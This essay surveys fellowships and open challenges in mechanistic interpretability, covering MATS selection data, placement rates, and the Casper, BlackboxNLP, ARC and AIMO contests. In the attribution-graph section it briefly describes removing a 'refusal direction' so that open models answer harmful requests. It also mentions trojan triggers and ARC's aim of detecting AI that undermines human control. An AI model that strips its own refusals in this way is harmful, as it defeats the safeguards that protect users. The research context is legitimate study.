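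Experimental design is another plausible contribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, recommends that both fields study puzzles, games and play. These tasks are richer than a typical laboratory exercise but more structured than ordinary life, and their objective rules narrow down the algorithms an animal or network could be using. Neuroscientists usually have practice designing such tasks, because a mouse can't follow written instructions and may stop cooperating after a few hundred trials. Interpretability researchers can run millions of trials, so a badly designed task is less of a setback for them, but it can still produce a misleading answer.

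## Fellowships as training and recruitment

Sussillo, Morcos and Lindsey had doctorates in neuroscience before they changed fields. People with less research experience often start with a fellowship, which pays for a few months of research under an experienced mentor. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes these programmes as the most common route into AI safety research for people outside the field. Most of the programmes cover far more than interpretability.

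### How the filter works

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recruits through MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), the largest of these programmes. *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (Nanda, 2025) asks applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 of them get five weeks of paid online training, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. The roughly eight people with the best projects then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley writing papers, and each pair meets Nanda for 90 minutes a week. Many stay on for another 3 to 12 months. By 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years, and seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies.

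MATS as a whole has too many applicants to read 12 hours of work from each. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers (5.7%), according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A language model removed those who clearly fell short and graded the rest. For experimental research, the grade was:

grade = 0.50 · mR + 0.35 · T + 0.15 · S

R is the score for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills such as communication. The multiplier m depends on how closely the applicant's experience matches the projects they want to join. It is 1 for a direct match, 0.85 for a related field and 0.60 for a distant one. If a neuroscientist and a machine-learning student both score 4 on everything, but her research counts as distant and the student's as a direct match, her grade is 3.2 and the student's is 4. The formula is therefore based on the assumption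 that research skill transfers only partly between fields.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares these grades with the mentors' choices. Across all applicants for experimental research, the grade predicted fairly well which ones mentors would rank (AUC 0.82), but largely because it also determined who reached the mentors. Among applicants who reached them, the AUC fell to 0.68. Fourteen people whom Nanda had trained failed the central screening, yet mentors ranked 57% of them, mostly through his separate process. This may be because a sample of someone's research shows ability that an application form doesn't, or because Nanda prefers people he already knows.

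Predicting how well a fellow will do is harder still. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows, and nobody can rate the research that rejected applicants would have done.

### Programmes compared

Anthropic runs its own fellowship and hires many of the fellows afterwards. The PIBBSS fellowship looks for researchers who study complex or intelligent behaviour in other fields. The organisation behind it, formerly also called PIBBSS, is now PrincInt, short for Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept the old name. Neuromatch mainly teaches courses, including ones in computational neuroscience, deep learning and "NeuroAI". It also runs a small research programme, Neuromatch's *AI Sentience Scholars*, which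 is the entry in this table:

| Programme | Length | Pay | Size | Acceptance rate | Intended applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | $6,400 a month, plus housing | About 120 per cohort | 5.7% (summer 2026) | Technical and policy researchers, with or without machine-learning experience |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week (mid-2026) | Over 200 since early 2025 | About 1.6% | Engineers and researchers, with or without a PhD |
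| PIBBSS | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, plus housing | About 20 | No figure given | PhD students and postdocs from fields including neuroscience |
| AI Sentience Scholars | 6 months, 8 hours a week | Up to $5,000, plus $3,000 for project costs | 8–10 | No figure given | Master's students to early postdocs, including neuroscientists |

The 1.6% figure comes from cleverhack, which cites a guide on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's stipend works out at about $16,700 a month. PIBBSS, the programme most clearly aimed at experienced researchers from other sciences, is paying its winter fellows in Cape Town less than a fifth of that, although it also provides accommodation.

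SPAR is a part-time, remote programme in which mentors supervise research projects. According to cleverhack, part-time remote programmes generally accept about 20% of applicants, so they are easier to enter than MATS, and they can also lead to it. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 profiles from nine other fellowships, found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, more than between MATS and any other technical programme.

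None of these programmes publishes how many of its fellows come from neuroscience. The best available count is for Nanda's four most recent cohorts as of 2025, which had one neuroscience postdoc among 33 people. Nine were doing or had recently finished doctorates in machine learning, and seven were undergraduates. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' degree levels but not their subjects. PIBBSS probably has a higher share of neuroscientists, but it has had only about 73 fellows since 2022, from fields including ecology and political theory. Even if a quarter were neuroscientists, that would be about 18 people. Neuromatch's programme is also open to neuroscientists, but its projects are about AI sentience and ethics, so it isn't a direct route into interpretability.

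Fellows can also pick up neuroscience methods from their mentors. Lindsey mentors in Anthropic's MATS stream (a group of fellows with a shared research agenda), where a computer scientist can learn how a neuroscientist designs experiments. MATS also lists Simplex, Adam Shai's organisation, among those its alumni co-founded.

### What placement rates leave out

MATS reports that 75% of fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* gives a similar figure, about 80%, for the nine fellowships together, but calls it rough. The figure covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to half of all fellows. People who left the field have less reason to mention it, which would push the figure up.

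Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time. The programme is therefore a serious route to a job there, but Anthropic chose the fellows from a very large pool, and some could probably have been hired without it.

Suppose 75 out of 100 fellows end up working in AI safety. If 60 of them would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 15 people. If only 10 would have, it added 65. The placement rate is 75% in both cases. Both 15 and 65 might be too high if the number of jobs is fixed, because a fellow who gets one may be taking it from another qualified person.

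Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, argues that the alternatives to MATS are often poor. A junior researcher might apply for a grant, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope to find a mentor there. Kidd adds that MATS rejects many proficient researchers and engineers who can't find anything better. His points make it plausible that the programme has an effect, but he helps run it, and his argument doesn't show how large the effect is.

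In the 2025 alumni survey behind MATS's analysis, 32 people said they had gained research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Only 123 people responded, and those with successful careers were probably more willing to do so. Résumés and references can also help one candidate be chosen over another without leading to any more good research.

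MATS could get a better estimate from the 63 people whom mentors ranked in summer 2026 but who ended up on the waiting list, because they resemble the fellows much more closely than the average applicant does. In two years, MATS could compare how many of them work in the field with how many of the 126 people who received offers do. Mentors presumably preferred the people they ranked higher, so part of any difference would still come from selection.

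Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS thought it plausible that one to five fellows accounted for most of a cohort's impact. If so, a programme's placement rate could be a poor guide to its impact.

### What the projects are about

MATS found that 52% of fellows' presentations in its winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) labels the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had advertised by theme, including mechanistic interpretability. Garg treats each project as a bet on which research will need people. But a list of projects doesn't show how many fellows joined each one or what they found, and one large stream may train more people than several small ones. The list also reflects mentors' interests, which may differ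 from applicants'.

Some fellowship projects have influenced the whole field. Nanda says that his fellows wrote the first paper on transcoders, nine months before Anthropic's better-known work on them. The 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham and colleagues lists MATS as an affiliation, alongside the research group EleutherAI and others. MATS had some part in that work, but the idea may not have begun as a fellowship project.

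### Fellows as a check on methods

Fellows are well placed to test other people's methods because they have a few months, a computing budget and, in many cases, no earlier results of their own to defend. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, so outsiders can often replicate their work.

One group of Anthropic fellows released software for making attribution graphs, which partially show how a model's features lead to a particular output. Suppose a graph for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" suggests that the model activates a "Texas" feature, which then promotes "Austin". A user can suppress "Texas", activate "California" and see whether the answer changes to "Sacramento". If it does, the feature has the predicted effect. If the answer stays the same, the graph may be wrong, or another part of the model may have compensated.

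Releasing the software lets other people attempt a replication, though it isn't one itself. They can test whether the method works on models that Anthropic didn't build, but they can't check a graph of a private Claude model because they don't have that model's activations.

Nanda's fellows showed that anyone could cheaply make open language models stop refusing harmful requests by removing a "refusal direction" from the models' activations. Researchers use the same operation to remove a property found by a probe. The outcome is easy to judge because the model either answers the harmful request or doesn't. Nanda says the result inspired projects at several leading AI companies, including a Meta paper on how to defend models against this method. Such follow-up work is better evidence of the result's value than publication alone. Removing the direction shows that refusal depends on it, but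 doesn't show that the direction represents only refusal.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project from MATS's Winter 2024 program, sets a stricter standard by using an explanation of a network to prove that the network performs at or above a stated level. For a small network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, checking every possible input would take 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. An explanation of how the network compares two numbers might let a researcher cover large groups of inputs at once, which would make the proof much shorter. If the explanation misses something important, the proof will be longer or guarantee less. A vague explanation isn't enough for such a proof, but these proofs are much harder to write for a large language model.

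Fellows have also found faults in popular tools. Nanda lists work on fundamental problems with sparse autoencoders, and later work that mostly fixed them. But the programmes' publication totals don't separate replications from new findings, so they don't show how often fellows check earlier results.

### Deadlines and mentors' agendas

Short programmes reward projects that produce something quickly. Getting into the main phase of Nanda's stream depends largely on a two-week sprint, and he tells applicants that the typical fellow publishes at least one paper at a leading conference as joint first author. A careful replication that finds a result holds only under some conditions is a risky choice for someone who needs a job a few months later. Nanda's ideal is an application from which he learns something new, which also favours discovery over checking. However, he asks for evidence both for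 and against a hypothesis, and calls publication a bonus.

Even successful projects usually take longer than the fellowship. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found publications by 12 of 87 fellows in a cohort with about six months to publish, and by 26 of 42 in a cohort with about two years. Extensions relieve some of the time pressure, and MATS says that more than 80% of fellows who apply for one get it.

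Fellows also have limited control over what they study. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. MATS first has to choose the mentors, and it tries to include experts with differing views. For winter 2024–25, 87 people offered to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but the programme expected only 80 fellows. In summer 2026, only 37% of those who accepted a place joined the stream they had ranked first, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

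A fellow who tests a mentor's own method may hope for a reference or a job from that mentor, whose work would suffer from a bad result. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent group would be a stronger check. Mentors do sometimes change their minds. Nanda has become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering a model. He still considers sparse autoencoders useful, but he warns applicants that it is easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would work as well.

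## Open challenges as tests of method

A fellow who tests a mentor's method may have a stake in the result, and for most large models nobody knows the right answer to check the method against. An open challenge can solve both problems. The organiser prepares a network they already know something about, keeps the answer secret and lets anyone look for it. Entrants can't pick a network that suits their method.

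### What a good challenge needs

To judge entries, the organiser of a challenge has to know the answer. They can build a network from a known program, using software such as Tracr, or train one on labels from a secret rule. A network built from a program has an exact answer, as the microprocessor did, but it may look nothing like a trained one. Training is more realistic, though the network may learn something other than the rule.

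The score should also be hard to earn without understanding the network. If entrants can run the network on as many inputs as they like, some will guess the rule from its outputs without examining its internals.

Finally, the cases that decide the result have to be new. Suppose a contest has 100 yes-or-no cases and 200 people answer by tossing coins. The average score will be about 50, but the best will probably be about 64. On 100 new cases, that winner would score about 50. The same thing happens when one team submits 200 slightly different versions and keeps the best.

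### Casper's image puzzle

Stephen Casper of MIT set two puzzles for interpretability researchers in February 2023. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he complains that researchers had mostly explained models and tasks that they had chosen for being easy to explain. He wanted to see how they would do when someone else chose the models and tasks.

The first puzzle was a small image network trained on handwritten digits. A secret rule labelled about half the images 1 and the rest 0, and the network matched the rule on about 96% of new images. Entrants had to find the rule and show how the network applied it. As a hint, Casper gave them a picture of a handwritten "1".

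Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it at a hackathon, in about 24 working hours plus a couple of days of further tests. They applied principal component analysis to a layer of 200 neurons and found that the images formed a V, with images labelled 0 at the corner and images labelled 1 along the two arms. One group of 48 neurons responded to images like the hint, and another 31 responded to images like its negative. The other 121 did nothing useful. If either group was active enough, the network labelled the image 1.

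They measured similarity by multiplying each pixel x of an image by c − ½, where c is the matching pixel of the hint, and adding up the results. Images in the middle of the range got a 0. Casper's actual rule used distance instead. It labelled an image 1 if its total pixel-by-pixel difference from the hint was small or large, and 0 if it was medium. The two rules look different, but if every pixel of the hint is pure black (0) or pure white (1), then

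Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2 Σ x(c − ½)

The first term on the right is the same for every image, so the distance and the similarity contain the same information. Handwritten digits have some grey at their edges, which makes the match approximate. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's version agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

They then tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swaps shouldn't change the output. The swaps left 93–94% of the network's labels unchanged. Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

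But another person found the rule by playing with the model and the hint, without studying the model's mechanism, so a contest that scored only the rule would have given full marks to both this solution and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's. Casper regrets giving the hint, though he is confident that the pair would have succeeded without it.

### A rule the transformer may never have learned

The second puzzle was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. Its secret rule was deliberately ugly. It starts with z = 0 and then:

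- adds 3 if x² < 200√y
- subtracts 2 if y² < 600√x
- rounds x^1.5 down, adds its remainder after division by 8, and subtracts 5
- adds 5.5 if y < 133 − x and z < −3

The label is 1 if z ends at zero or above. For x = 16 and y = 25, z goes to 3, then 1, then −4 (because 64 leaves no remainder), then 1.5, so the label is 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no trace of this arithmetic. When they fixed the attention pattern at its average, the network still gave the same answer for about 93% of pairs. Most of the computation seemed to happen in the embeddings. Each value of x and y moved the residual stream along two important directions, and the network answered 1 if the total was high enough along both. When this explanation was tested with causal scrubbing, about 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

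They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes on the 113-by-113 grid and filled in the gaps from nearby points. If so, the weights didn't contain the original program, and nobody could have read it from them. Casper had asked for the program and could have refused the solution, but he accepted it "with an asterisk" and took it as evidence against the hope that trained networks usually contain neat programs.

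The decision seems right to me for scoring, because an automatic check for the program would have given zero to a useful explanation of the network.

That program also doesn't fully describe what the network does, because the network gets about 1.4% of the grid wrong, or roughly 180 pairs, and the program can't predict any of those mistakes. A better contest would score explanations on how well they predict the network's own behaviour, including its errors and its responses to interventions.

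### Two explanations of one network

A few months later, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* gave a different account of the same transformer. It treats each value of x as a row of the grid, coloured red where the label is 1 and blue where it is 0. Every row follows one of six patterns, such as all red, or blue then red. In this account, the network builds the patterns from a few simple operations, such as painting the right-hand part of a row blue.

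Four of the network's 1,024 ordinary neurons perform these operations. With the rest of the layer and the residual stream set to zero, their sum matched the network's answers on 98.7% of pairs. Attention also mattered more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. Fixing all eight heads at their averages left 92.9% of answers unchanged, but leaving head 2 free raised this to 97.1%, and leaving heads 2 and 4 free raised it to 98.9%. A classifier could recover x perfectly from the activations after attention, but y only 78% of the time. This suggests that the network represents the row precisely but represents where the colour should change only roughly. The network made no mistakes on rows of a single colour, which partly answers Casper's open question of why the errors cluster near curved boundaries.

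The two accounts may overlap more than they seem to. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's network adds a number for x to a number for y and compares the total with a threshold. Each row has a fixed x, so if the number for y rises steadily across the row, everything to the right of some cutoff passes, which is very close to painting part of the row.

They do differ on attention, and causal scrubbing didn't reveal the problem. An explanation can preserve 94% of a network's answers and still miss a component that matters. The later account has weaknesses too, since its author picked the four neurons deliberately and measured their success on the same grid. The author also set a transformer's weights by hand to reproduce the original rule exactly, which shows that a transformer can work that way but not that Casper's does.

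Casper next announced a contest about trojans, hidden triggers that make an image network misbehave. Entrants would produce pictures to help people recognise 12 known triggers from eight choices each. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best existing method had reached 49%. A second task had four secret triggers. The contest would score explanations by whether they helped someone, which avoids arguments over whether they count as mechanisms.

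### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a larger comparison in 2025, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two tracks on four language models, from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The tasks included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the "Mary and John" sentences.

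In the circuit track, entrants ranked a model's components or connections by importance. The organisers kept between 0.1% and 50% of them, replaced the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt, and calculated:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term measures how strongly the output favors the right answer. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit scores −4 and the proposed circuit scores 2, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A proposed circuit that scored 8 would have a faithfulness of 1.5, because its output would favor the right answer more strongly than the full model's does.

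Whether a faithfulness score of 1.5 is better than 1 depends on whether the goal is to find circuits that perform well or circuits that behave like the model. CPR measures performance as the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. CMD measures similarity to the model as the area between that curve and 1, so a smaller area is better. An entrant can raise CPR by leaving out components that work against the right answer, even though those components are part of how the model works.

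The table compares the best existing method with the best entry in five cases:

| Model and task | CMD, existing (lower is better) | CMD, entry | CPR, existing (higher is better) | CPR, entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Llama, Mary and John | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Gemma, Mary and John | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
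| Llama, multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.22 |

Arad and colleagues judge the entries better than or comparable to the strongest existing methods, which is fair for most of the table but not for the last row. The most successful ideas were modest. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another recalculated each connection's score on different samples of the data and dropped those that helped in some samples but hurt in others.

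In the second track, entrants had to find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. If an entrant has found the carry in 17 + 25, replacing it with the value from 12 + 13, which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

The track's only team extended an existing method that rotates the activations until a few of the new axes hold the variable. Adding a non-linear step raised the average score in Llama from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 84% for its continent. For the carry, the new method scored 53% and the old one 54%.

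Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible non-linear method might find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. Hidden test prompts don't remove this danger, because a method that has itself learned to compute the carry could also compute it for new sums. A random network would be a useful control.

BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) tested methods well on unseen cases. It limited teams to two submissions a week, and the hidden "Mary and John" sentences used names and objects that did not appear in the public test data. It was weaker at checking methods against ground truth, because nobody knows the complete circuit for any of these tasks in an ordinary language model. The results include a column for InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to contain known circuits, but that column has scores only for existing methods, not for the new entries.

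### ARC's contest on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a problem whose answer can be checked by anyone with enough computing power. Entrants receive the weights of a plain network of ReLU layers and must estimate each output neuron's average activation over random inputs. The organisers get the reference answer by running the network on an enormous number of inputs, which entrants don't have enough computing power to do.

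For a single neuron, someone could calculate the average output without running the network. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Their weighted sum is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average after the ReLU is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating it by running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.3.

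The second layer is harder, because the ReLU's outputs no longer follow a bell curve. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, carries forward the averages, how neurons vary together, and some corrections to the bell shape. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that this beats sampling in wide networks. But small errors build up from layer to layer, so the method does worse in deeper networks.

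The networks in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* have random weights and have learned nothing, so they contain no features or circuits to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ultimately wants to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in an unusual situation that might never come up in a sample of inputs. It hopes to find a method that works on random networks first, then adapt it to each step of training.

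The score in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the page of the company that runs the contest, is:

score = average squared error × max(k, compute used / compute allowed)

Lower scores are better. The constant k, which was 0.5 in one version of the rules, stops an inaccurate method from winning just because it uses very little compute. The organisers count arithmetic operations instead of time, so faster hardware doesn't help. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

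The prize pool began at $100,000, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) added $50,000. The network changed in each round:

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | about 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In the warm-up, the leading entries seem to have combined ARC's method with small trained networks. In Phase 1, with four times as many layers, variations on sampling tended to do best, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). This was the first serious test of ARC's expectation, and the result, which went against it, is one of the more informative from any of these contests.

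*A technique census of Phase 1*, by an entrant called jamesrahenry with help from a language model, surveyed the public write-ups. A method that tracked only averages and how pairs of neurons vary together had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Multiplying its estimates by 0.992 cut that error to about a third. This matched ARC's more elaborate method with a five-hundredth of the compute, but nobody had worked out why 0.992 was the right number.

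Many of the sampling methods also used the weights. One team first worked out which neurons were almost always off, almost always on, or uncertain, then concentrated its samples on the uncertain ones. At this depth, the best published methods combined some analysis with a lot of sampling, so the contest doesn't show that looking inside a network is useless.

The survey covers only what people chose to publish, and jamesrahenry writes that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had errors far lower than any published technique could explain. In an August 2026 update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry reports that both disappeared after a final rescoring, without a technical explanation. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, another entrant pointed out a submission that used exactly the same amount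 of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. That doesn't prove cheating, but a test on new networks can catch this kind of behaviour. ARC planned to decide the final ranking on networks that no entrant had seen.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. This change is a sensible way to encourage the research ARC wants, but it makes a win by those methods less impressive. The organisers also banned any computation that their counter couldn't measure and cut the daily limit from 50 submissions per team to 10.

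ARC also offers separate prizes for ideas, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code. A judge has to decide which ideas qualify, as Casper did with his asterisk, but because the prizes are separate, that judgement doesn't affect the accuracy ranking.

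Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. One entrant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but searches in early December found no final results. The organisers had tentatively scheduled a workshop for 11–12 December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

The contest draws on ARC's conjecture that, for any computation with random inputs, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as sampling. Sampling's squared error after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over all n grows without limit. A stronger version of the conjecture was that some mechanistic method can always keep the corresponding sum finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found methods that do this for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample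 doesn't refute the original conjecture or settle which method is best for the contest's networks.

### Telling robust from spurious reasoning

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge is closer to a practical use of interpretability. AIMO is a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad-style mathematics problems. According to Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, entrants receive a problem and a model that competed in AIMO, and must decide whether the model answers that problem robustly. The organisers call a model "robust" if it passed all their checks, and "spurious" if they changed the problem and confirmed from the model's answers that it relies on at least one misleading pattern.

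The score is accuracy on a hidden test set. One track has no limit on model size. Another is limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, to keep methods such as sparse autoencoders practical for entrants. Entrants could also apply for time on a cluster of up to 128 powerful GPUs.

The labels come from behaviour, so an entrant might be able to reproduce them by changing the problems in the same way, without looking inside the model. A method could also rely on a spurious pattern by learning to recognise particular models rather than how they reason, especially since the practice set covers every type of model in the test set. Testing on types of model that are not in the practice set and comparing each entry with the best method that uses only outputs would help rule this out.

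The deadline was 25 October 2026, and the workshop is due on 11 December. A web search in early December found no results.

### Smaller puzzles and neuroscience's own contests

The trading firm Jane Street published a network with hand-designed weights and asked people to work out what it did. The answer was MD5, a standard function that turns data into a short fingerprint. That answer is exact and would be very hard to guess from outputs alone, but skill at reading a hand-built network may not carry over to trained ones. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, sets monthly puzzles, which are good practice. The AI company Martian has offered a prize for interpretability research, which is more subjective to judge than a puzzle with one hidden answer.

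Neuroscience's contests usually reward prediction or performance rather than explanation. In the Algonauts Project and the Sensorium competition, entrants predict recorded brain activity and are scored on responses they haven't seen. This guards well against overfitting, but a model can predict a brain's responses well without working the way the brain does. Entrants in the 1,000-neuron challenge build a small network that controls a simulated agent. The size limit may encourage designs that people can understand, but the score depends on what the agent achieves.

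Lindsay's proposal to test neuroscience methods on artificial networks could also be run as a contest. Entrants would get recordings as limited and noisy as those from an animal, and have to recover a mechanism that only the organisers knew.

### Who took part

The contests have been less successful at bringing new people into the field. The BlackboxNLP task attracted four teams, but two of them shared eight of their nine members. A third included Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who were also among the organisers. The hidden test set limits any advantage this gave them, but the contest clearly attracted mostly people who already worked in the field.

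Casper's puzzles did somewhat better for their size. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn already had some experience, and several others who tried the puzzles got stuck. But a relative newcomer wrote the second account of the transformer during a three-month research grant, as their first technical post on the forum where it appeared. They had something specific to dispute because the puzzle was small and had a public answer.

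ARC's contest reached many more people. One entrant counted 1,405 graded submissions in Phase 1, although a single team could make dozens a day. Most entrants used screen names, so their backgrounds are hard to establish. At least one team adapted mathematics that cosmologists use. Its method cut the error of ARC's approach by 77% on 32-layer networks but was still about eight times worse than a leading sampling method.

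ARC encouraged contest entrants to use language models, and one participant wrote that his AI tools "did the bulk of the work" and that he had felt "kind of worthless". Such a contest can still test a method, but a high score is poor evidence that the entrant has learned to do interpretability research.

In their published accounts, the organisers don't mention anyone being hired because of a contest or identify any entrant as a neuroscientist. Some neuroscientists may have entered under screen names, but the contests ran through a language-processing workshop, AI safety forums and machine-learning competitions, where a neuroscientist not already interested in AI would be unlikely to come across them.
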